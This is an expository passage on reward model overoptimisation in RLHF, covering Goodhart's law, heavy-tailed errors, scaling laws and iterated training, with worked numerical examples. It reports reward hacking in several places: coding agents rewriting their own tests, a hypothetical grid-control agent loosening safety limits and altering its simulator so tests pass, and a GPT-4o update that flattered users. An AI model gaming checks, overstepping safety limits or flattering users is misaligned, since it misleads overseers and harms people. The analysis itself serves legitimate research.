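The split depends partly on convention, because comparisons don't fix the zero point of the learned reward. Raising every score by the same amount shrinks the first part and enlarges the last. It is convenient to set the zero point so that the reward model neither overrates nor underrates the reference policy's responses on average, which makes the last part zero before training.

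### Why training finds overrated responses

Suppose ten responses are equally good, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring response is overrated by 1.5 on average. This rises to 2.5 with 100 responses and 3.2 with 1,000. The reward model has no bias towards any response, but best-of-$n$ sampling picks the one with the highest error.

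Training under a KL penalty has a similar effect. Write the learned reward as $\hat r=r+e$, where $r$ is the true reward and $e$ the error. The exact solution depends only on the total $\hat r$, so an error of 1 raises a response's probability as much as a real improvement of 1. Let $\eta=1/\beta$ be the strength of optimisation. For any property $f$ of the responses to a prompt, differentiating the exact solution gives

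$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(f,\hat r).$$

So the average of $f$ rises whenever $f$ and the learned reward are positively correlated among the current policy's responses. Taking $f$ to be the error and then the true reward gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(e)+\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r,e),\qquad \frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r)+\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r,e).$$

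If the errors are unrelated to the true reward, the covariance is zero. The true reward then keeps growing, and so does the overrating as long as the errors vary. The true reward falls only if better responses tend to have lower errors and this negative covariance outweighs the variance of the true reward.

These quantities change during training because they describe the current policy's responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the misspecification "decision-dependent" for this reason. But the reward model usually stays fixed (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*), so its errors tend to get worse as the policy changes.

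Even with unlimited comparisons of the original policy's responses and unlimited training, optimising against a reward model may not produce the best policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that can't represent the true reward exactly. Fitting it gives the best approximation for the responses people compared, but a different approximation might be better for the trained policy's responses.

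### A useful reward that selects a bad response

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt has three possible responses. Quality is the probability that a response is acceptable. The learned reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature, such as confident formatting.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
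| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Learned reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

This reward would look good in a test. Its correlation with quality is 0.88 across the reference policy's responses. When the reference policy produces two different responses, the reward ranks them correctly 92% of the time. Every mistake involves response 3, which is the worst of the three but has the highest score.

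Gans works out what happens before training and in the limit of a vanishing penalty. The exact solution gives the cases in between.

| Penalty β | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average learned reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 2% | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
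| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces response 2 with response 1, which is what the developer wants. By $\beta=0.035$ response 2 has almost disappeared, and stronger optimisation can only replace response 1 with response 3. Quality peaks at about this point, because the covariance between quality and the learned reward has fallen to zero. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.008, the policy is worse than before training.

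The learned reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress. But between $\beta=0.035$ and the limit, the learned reward rises by 0.02 while quality falls by 0.46.

In the limit, the policy falls 0.5 short of always giving response 1. If we set the zero point using the reference policy's average, underrating response 1 accounts for 0.09 of this and overrating response 3 for 0.43. Optimisation contributes −0.02, so a better optimiser could not help.

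The example shows only that this can happen. It depends on a bad response scoring higher than every good one, which may or may not be common in reward models. However, a real prompt has an astronomical number of possible responses, and one bad response that outscores the good ones is enough if the optimiser can find it.

### Noise and extrapolation

People often describe this kind of failure with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea to a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised in the 1990s. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), describes four mechanisms that the law covers, with very different consequences for training.

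Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The expected true reward of a response with score $\hat r$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\hat r]=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2}\;\hat r.$$

If both variances are 1, half of a high score is luck, on average. The highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of 3.5 and an average true reward of 1.8. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The true reward is lower than the score, but it still rises with more optimisation, and picking the highest-scoring response is still the best choice.

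That changes if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one response scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.1. Their expected true rewards are 1.5 and 2.3, so the lower-scoring response is the better choice. *Embedded Agency* suggests that Bayesian reasoning can deal with regressional Goodhart, and this correction is an example. The correction requires the developer to know how noisy each score is.

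Extremal Goodhart happens when a reward model is wrong outside the range of its data, and it can happen even if the data has no noise. Suppose people compared summaries of 20 to 40 words, and each extra word in that range adds 0.05 to the true reward. Beyond 40 words, each extra word subtracts 0.05. A reward model that fits a straight line will be exactly right about every summary in the dataset, but it will score a 60-word summary 1 point above a 40-word one when the longer summary is actually 1 point worse.

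Nothing in the dataset shows that the trend reverses, and more comparisons of short summaries would not reveal it either. This is why *Embedded Agency* compares the two mechanisms to interpolation and extrapolation, and says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate. Enough comparisons of long summaries would prevent the mistake here, but the developer would have to collect them before knowing that training would produce long summaries.

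In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that informative answers tend to be longer. A reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative. According to the paper, this should look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments.

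In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this out because the models in its experiments were too weak to do it, and warned that its measured curves might not hold for stronger ones. That caution now matters in practice because coding agents have been found rewriting their own tests, as surveyed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

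### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

The regression formula is reassuring partly because it assumes normally distributed errors, which are rarely extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $x$. When the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary response.

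For example, suppose the true reward is normal with variance 1 and the error has variance 3. The next table compares a normal error with a heavy-tailed error that follows a Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Learned reward | Expected true reward, normal error | Expected true reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.2 |

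With the heavy-tailed error, a higher score predicts a worse response. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves more generally that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the measure. With normal errors, Goodhart's law is only very weak.

Developers use a KL penalty to keep the model close to the reference policy, as a guard against errors in the learned reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this may not work if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, because some policies then have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

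The construction makes extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the original policy produces scores above some large number $t$ with a tiny probability, and a new policy does so with probability $1/t$. This adds about 1 or more to the average score, because about one in every $t$ responses now scores above $t$. The KL divergence between the two policies depends on how rare such scores were originally. The table compares a power-law tail, where the original probability is $t^{-3}$, with an exponential tail, where it is $e^{-t}$.

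| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, power-law tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | 1.00 nats |

With a power-law tail, the policy can get the same gain while staying almost identical to the old one, by aiming at rarer and more extreme scores. If the true reward has a light tail, such a small change in the policy hardly affects it. The learned reward can then be arbitrarily high while the true reward is no better than before training, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

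They also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. Which theorem applies is partly an empirical question, so they examined two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

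They also searched for strings that this reward model overrated. If the policy produced the best one 1% of the time, its KL divergence would increase by more than 13 nats and its average reward by less than 0.03, which is far too little to justify the divergence. A stronger search might find worse cases, because there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings.

However, light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the errors are also independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. They give an example where the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have any error. The highest scores then always go to mediocre responses, and strong optimisation brings the true reward back to its starting level. They suspect that some dependence between the errors and the true reward explains why experiments find overoptimisation even though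 reward models appear to have light tails.

The theorem about heavy tails proves that bad policies exist near the reference policy, but training may not find them. The theorem still undermines the idea that a small KL divergence is evidence of safety. A bounded reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it could introduce a new error. For instance, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

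### Very capable optimisers

The policies considered so far write text for a reward model to score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that acts in the world and is rewarded for the outcome, however it achieves it. Such rewards are attractive because a developer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The danger is that a capable agent can choose from a huge range of strategies.

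They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the performance of a robot controlled by a random, untrained network and that of a superintelligent robot maximising a random reward. The first robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second would rearrange the world to suit its reward, and almost any such arrangement would be terrible for people.

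In one example, a coding agent runs an energy grid's software, and its reward depends on avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent could do little harm, because nobody would accept its code. The developer could forbid this trick but could not list all the others in advance.

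Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the true reward $r$ the learned reward $\hat r$ must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r;\hat r)\;\geq\;\frac{1}{p_{\max}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}\big(\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The true reward has mean $\bar V$ and standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ when the agent maximises a reward unrelated to it. For each outcome, Marklund and colleagues consider the probability that a capable agent would achieve it, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest of these probabilities.

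The divergence is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Picking out only one is not enough, because the developer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. The learned reward must in effect contain a list of backups, and $1/p_{\max}$ is about how far down the list the agent has to go to reach one it can achieve.

If the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If no outcome can be achieved with a probability above one in a billion, the learned reward must contain at least 4 billion bits of information about the true one. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so this requires at least 4 billion comparisons, hundreds of times more than the roughly five million used for Arena's reward model.

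The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so nothing the agent learns about one outcome applies to another. But reward models are useful because they do generalise between outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the bound remains huge if similar outcomes tend to be either all achievable or all impossible.

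That argument seems weaker than the theorem. If some broad group, such as "the grid keeps running as it does now", is achievable almost everywhere, $p_{\max}$ is close to 1 and the minimum drops to about 4 bits. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe reward is out of reach, though a low minimum wouldn't prove that the agent was safe. The theorem also assumes that the developer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, which rules out later corrections.

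A second theorem, Goldilocks' law, shows that limited optimisation can help. Under a mild condition, some learned reward and some penalty strength will let the agent do better than an untrained one, however few bits the developer can communicate. In the three-response example, quality also rises until $\beta$ reaches about 0.035 and then falls, but a developer can't use either result to locate the peak.

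### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

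OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes give better ratings to more agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

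A modest change in the weights on reward signals can make training encourage a behaviour it would otherwise discourage. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 points on user ratings. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4, so training discourages it. With weights of 60% and 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.2, so training makes it more common wherever the policy can produce it.

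More ratings would not have corrected this, because the ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked at that moment. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The reward rated flattering answers higher than OpenAI's intended standard would have, so optimisation produced more of them.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was likely to share the reward's error. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively.

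OpenAI offered this explanation as an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

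## How much optimisation a given amount of data supports

OpenAI learned from users that its update had made GPT‑4o worse. A developer would rather know in advance how far to optimise against a reward model, which requires measuring the true reward at many points during optimisation. This is very expensive with human labellers, because detecting a small change at each point can take thousands of new judgments.

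### A large reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton) replaced human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, known as the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always picking the one with the higher score. The team used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and recorded the gold reward throughout, which cost very little.

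One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-$n$ sampling selected using a reward model with 12 million parameters.

| Responses drawn | Selected answer | Learned reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
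| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer was found within ten draws, but by a hundred draws a wrong answer with a higher learned reward had replaced it. The last row shows that the gold reward is also only a model's output, since it ranks the pothole above the sponge.

Single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-$n$, the researchers calculated the divergence as $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With the gold reward set to zero before optimisation, the curves that fitted best were

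$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$. At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the policy is worse than before optimisation. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently after its peak, and the gain runs out at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

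Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had results only up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold reward well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, because many curves can fit the same points but predict poorly beyond them.

The researchers attribute most of the $b$ term to extremal Goodhart, since selecting on normally distributed noise would never make the gold reward fall.

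Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than the other method, both to reach peak gold reward and to overoptimise, so a limit in nats that suits one method can be quite wrong for the other. The methods looked more alike in plots of gold reward against learned reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. This trend was smooth enough to predict the peak for a reward model of a given size.

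With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Guessing gives a log loss of 0.693, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686. Four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, whereas one pass through 8,000 different ones gave 0.655, so the models needed new comparisons rather than more training on the old ones. Above this threshold, more data led to a higher gold reward and less overoptimisation, but the researchers found no simple formula for the relationship. They also warned that other results inside OpenAI contradicted their finding that the threshold did not depend on model size.

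In a comparison of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with.

In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much as stopping the training early would have done. This is awkward for developers who rely on the penalty to guard against errors in the reward model. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, choosing the penalty's weight amounts to choosing when to stop, and a developer still needs to know where the gold reward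 peaks.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, who proposed the sign estimator, have since studied how the best stopping point depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) starts with a simplified model, in which the true rewards of a huge pool of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any prompt, each response in the pool has a probability $p$ of being relevant. The developer gets $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their rewards.

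The policy then picks a relevant response. On average, it may diverge by at most $K$ nats from a reference policy that ignores the rewards. Let $\Delta$ be its gain, meaning its average true reward minus $\mu$. Whatever the developer does with the comparisons,

$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the limit on divergence, a standard inequality states that moving $K$ nats from a distribution can raise the average of any quantity $f$ to at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the original average of $e^f$. Take $f=t(r-\mu)$ for some positive number $t$. Because the rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

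$$\Delta\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why the gold reward in the earlier experiments first rose with the square root of the KL divergence.

The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The developer has learned nothing about any other response, so picking one gives an average reward of $\mu$. The best possible strategy is to pick the best of the relevant responses that people compared, or an unknown one if all of those are below average. The best of $N$ independent normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and the 1 in the formula accounts for the unknown response.

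In this second argument, the developer knows the exact reward of every compared response, which is far more than comparisons reveal. The ceiling therefore applies to any method of fitting a reward, even with perfectly accurate labels.

The next table works out the ceiling for $p=0.001$, an arbitrary value chosen for illustration.

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain | KL divergence worth using | Best-of-$n$ with that divergence |
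|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.3σ | 0.8 nats | $n$ = 5 |
| 3,000 | 2.0σ | 1.9 nats | $n$ = 18 |
| 30,000 | 2.9σ | 4.1 nats | $n$ = 165 |
| 300,000 | 3.6σ | 6.4 nats | $n$ ≈ 1,600 |
| 3,000,000 | 4.2σ | 8.7 nats | $n$ ≈ 16,000 |

As a practical rule, the allowed divergence $K$ should grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once there are plenty of comparisons, ten times as many justify about 2.3 more nats. Allowing less divergence than this leaves some of the possible gain unused, while allowing more risks overoptimising without increasing the maximum gain. Returns diminish so severely that doubling the gain available from 300,000 comparisons would take about 65 trillion.

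A developer can use the rule to adjust $K$ when the dataset grows, but not to choose a starting value, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. If $p$ is a tenth of what the developer thinks, the effect is the same as having a tenth of the comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get fairly close to the ceiling. Their method takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compares every pair once and ranks the responses by their share of wins. Each response appears in many comparisons, so noise in the labels largely averages out. With enough data and a large enough $K$, the gain has the same form as the ceiling, with $p\sqrt{2M}$ in place of $1+2pM$. The ceiling is then at most about $\sqrt2$ times the gain.

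However, the theorem doesn't explain why the gold reward eventually falls. In this construction, the learned reward of a response is its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Responses with higher scores are therefore better on average, so too much optimisation brings no further improvement but does no harm. Ordinary reward models don't have this guarantee, and their errors can make the gold reward fall instead of levelling off.

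The model also assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues relies on a similar assumption and is open to the same objection. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the formula describes real reward models.

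### From 600 comparisons to 300,000

Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its choices. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena. For each of 1,000 prompts, a fixed language model wrote 600 responses, which were divided into 300 pairs. The researchers trained the reward models on datasets of different sizes and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For every reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward and the $n$ that gave it.

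If the data are the limit, the peak should rise linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, this form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$, so increasing $M$ has diminishing returns.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. A line in $\log M$, without the square root, explained 99.0%, and a statistical test did not distinguish between the two forms. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger models with noiseless labels. The choice of form affects extrapolation. Compared with the rise from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted further rise from 300,000 to 300 million is 85% as large with the square root and 111% as large with the plain logarithm.

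The researchers repeated the experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The square-root form still explained about 95–96% of the variation. It also held when they replaced best-of-$n$ with the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which they calculated by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses.

These results cover a narrower situation than RLHF in practice. All the labels came from a model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy. They used the gold reward to find the best $n$, which a developer with only a learned reward can't do. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered a thousand. The curve therefore reflects both more comparisons and more varied prompts, and collecting extra pairs on the same prompts might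 help less.

The gold rewards weren't normally distributed either. On the four prompts the researchers examined, they leaned towards low scores. The formula fitted anyway, which suggests that it doesn't require normality, although heavy tails could change the result.

### Fresh comparisons between rounds

Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. In iterated RLHF, the developer instead trains a policy for a while, asks people to compare its new responses, fits a new reward model and continues training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early version in which developers updated the reward model and the policy about once a week.

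The same work includes a test for overoptimisation that needs no gold reward. The researchers split their human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against only one of the models. The two models' scores for the policy agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. A developer can use such a gap as a signal to collect new data. However, the test only detects errors that differ between the two reward models. If the labellers favour long answers, both models will learn that bias and their scores will still agree.

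Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict how much fresh data would help. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(a-b\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k.$$

The last term, $b\,d\log k$, is the benefit of iterating for $k$ rounds. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so early rounds add the most. The prediction must fail for very large $k$, because this term grows without limit.

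*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the idea over four rounds. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. After one round, strong optimisation pushed the gold reward below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, this no longer happened to policies that restarted from the supervised model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version tested.

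The best version pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the supervised model in each round. Pooling gave the final reward model four times as much data as the first, which could explain much of its advantage. But policies also improved when the reward model used only the latest comparisons, so responses from a recent policy are more useful than the same number from the original policy.

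Restarting mattered because overoptimised policies were hard to repair. When training continued from the previous round's policy, its responses had already lost much of their variety, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a compromise between the old starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

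In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested fresh data against old data, using the same number of comparisons. They trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma models on choices simulated by a larger reward model, which Google DeepMind had fitted to real human feedback. One method collected every comparison from the original policy. Another updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and did much better. The best method also chose the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain, according to 100 small networks attached to the reward model. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched what the first method achieved with 200,000.

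They project that the advantage would grow to a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons, but this extends a fitted curve well beyond the data. The simulated labeller also judged the final policies, so the experiment can't show whether the policies had learned to exploit the labeller's mistakes. The tenfold saving doesn't contradict the ceiling of Aouad and colleagues, because that ceiling doesn't apply when pairs are chosen based on earlier answers.

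Reward models can become outdated quickly in real products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Meta's chat apps. On batches of comparisons collected after its training, each reward model predicted 50% to 55% of annotators' choices in live conversations, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model also trained on the new batch predicted 63% to 67%. Changes in the policy explain only part of this gap, because the users and their conversations also changed.

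Meta's team derived a practical limit on optimisation from its past releases. Before releasing a version, the team measured how often a reward model preferred its responses to the previous version's. This rate was usually 50% to 65% for successful versions. For version 12, it was 70.7% on conversations from real users but only 43.7% on internal ones, and the engagement of active users fell by 2.9% after release. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. This rule limits the learned reward directly instead of the KL divergence, but the numbers come from one product whose goal was engagement, which may differ from what is good for users.

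New labels are expensive, but a developer can get some of their benefit by reweighting old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes refitting the reward model during training, with more weight on comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to write. This made the reward model more accurate on the policy's own responses and led to a higher final reward without new data. Reweighting can't help with kinds of response that are missing from the old comparisons.

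Fresh data can also make things worse, because the policy writes the responses that people compare and so affects what the next reward model learns. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that ordinary training ignores this influence, and that retraining on responses that exploit the reward model's errors can reinforce those errors. In a simulation with a small reward network trained on only the 50 most recent samples, the policy first approached the best response and then drifted away. The problem was most likely when the network was too simple to represent the true reward, and larger networks reduced it.

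Their remedy changes a response's reward according to how retraining on it would move its score. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the change is proportional to

$$-\big(\hat r-r\big)\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi}\hat r\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights and the second factor measures how easily its score moves. An overrated response therefore loses reward before the policy learns to produce it often. The true reward $r$ is unknown, so a practical version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed in its latest update.

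Gauthier and colleagues tried both versions on a 1-billion-parameter language model, with another model supplying the preferences and a third judging the answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the simulated preferences beat standard iterated training 63% of the time, and the practical version beat it 55% of the time, a small margin. The experiment updated only the last layer of the reward model, so a full-sized reward model may need the correction less. Keeping older comparisons in the dataset, as Wolf and colleagues did in their best version, may be a simpler protection.

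## What can go wrong in training when the reward is right

If a developer had enough good comparisons to make the learned reward exactly right, it would neither underrate the best policy nor overrate the trained one, so incomplete optimisation would be the only remaining source of lost reward. But this applies only to the average reward on the training prompts. A developer may also care how often the model gives each of several acceptable answers, or how it behaves on prompts unlike those in training, and a correct reward doesn't determine either.

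### From 70% to almost always

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the reward reflects this exactly, with a gap of $\log(70/30)$, or 0.85. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the exact solution of the penalised objective gives them in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\left(\frac{70}{30}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Even when the reward contains no error, the model's answers depend on the penalty weight. With a weight of 1, the model gives A 70% of the time, matching the people. With a weight of 0.1, it gives A about 4,800 times as often as B.

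An uneven reference policy distorts the result further, because it multiplies these odds by its own. The next table shows how often the trained model gives A.

| Reference policy gives A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99.998% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 98% |

A smaller $\beta$ overcomes a reference policy that hardly ever gives A, but only by exaggerating people's preference for A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. They attribute it mainly to the reference policy. In pairs of responses they drew from language models, the reference policy usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, even though the reward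 model's preferences were often fairly balanced.

They suspect that length explains much of this. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer texts are less likely. If each token has a probability of one half, a response with 20 extra tokens is about a million times less likely. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because training still moves the policy towards the wrong target. Replacing the KL divergence with other standard measures of distance from the reference policy doesn't remove it either.

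Their remedy is to drop the reference policy and reward variety directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

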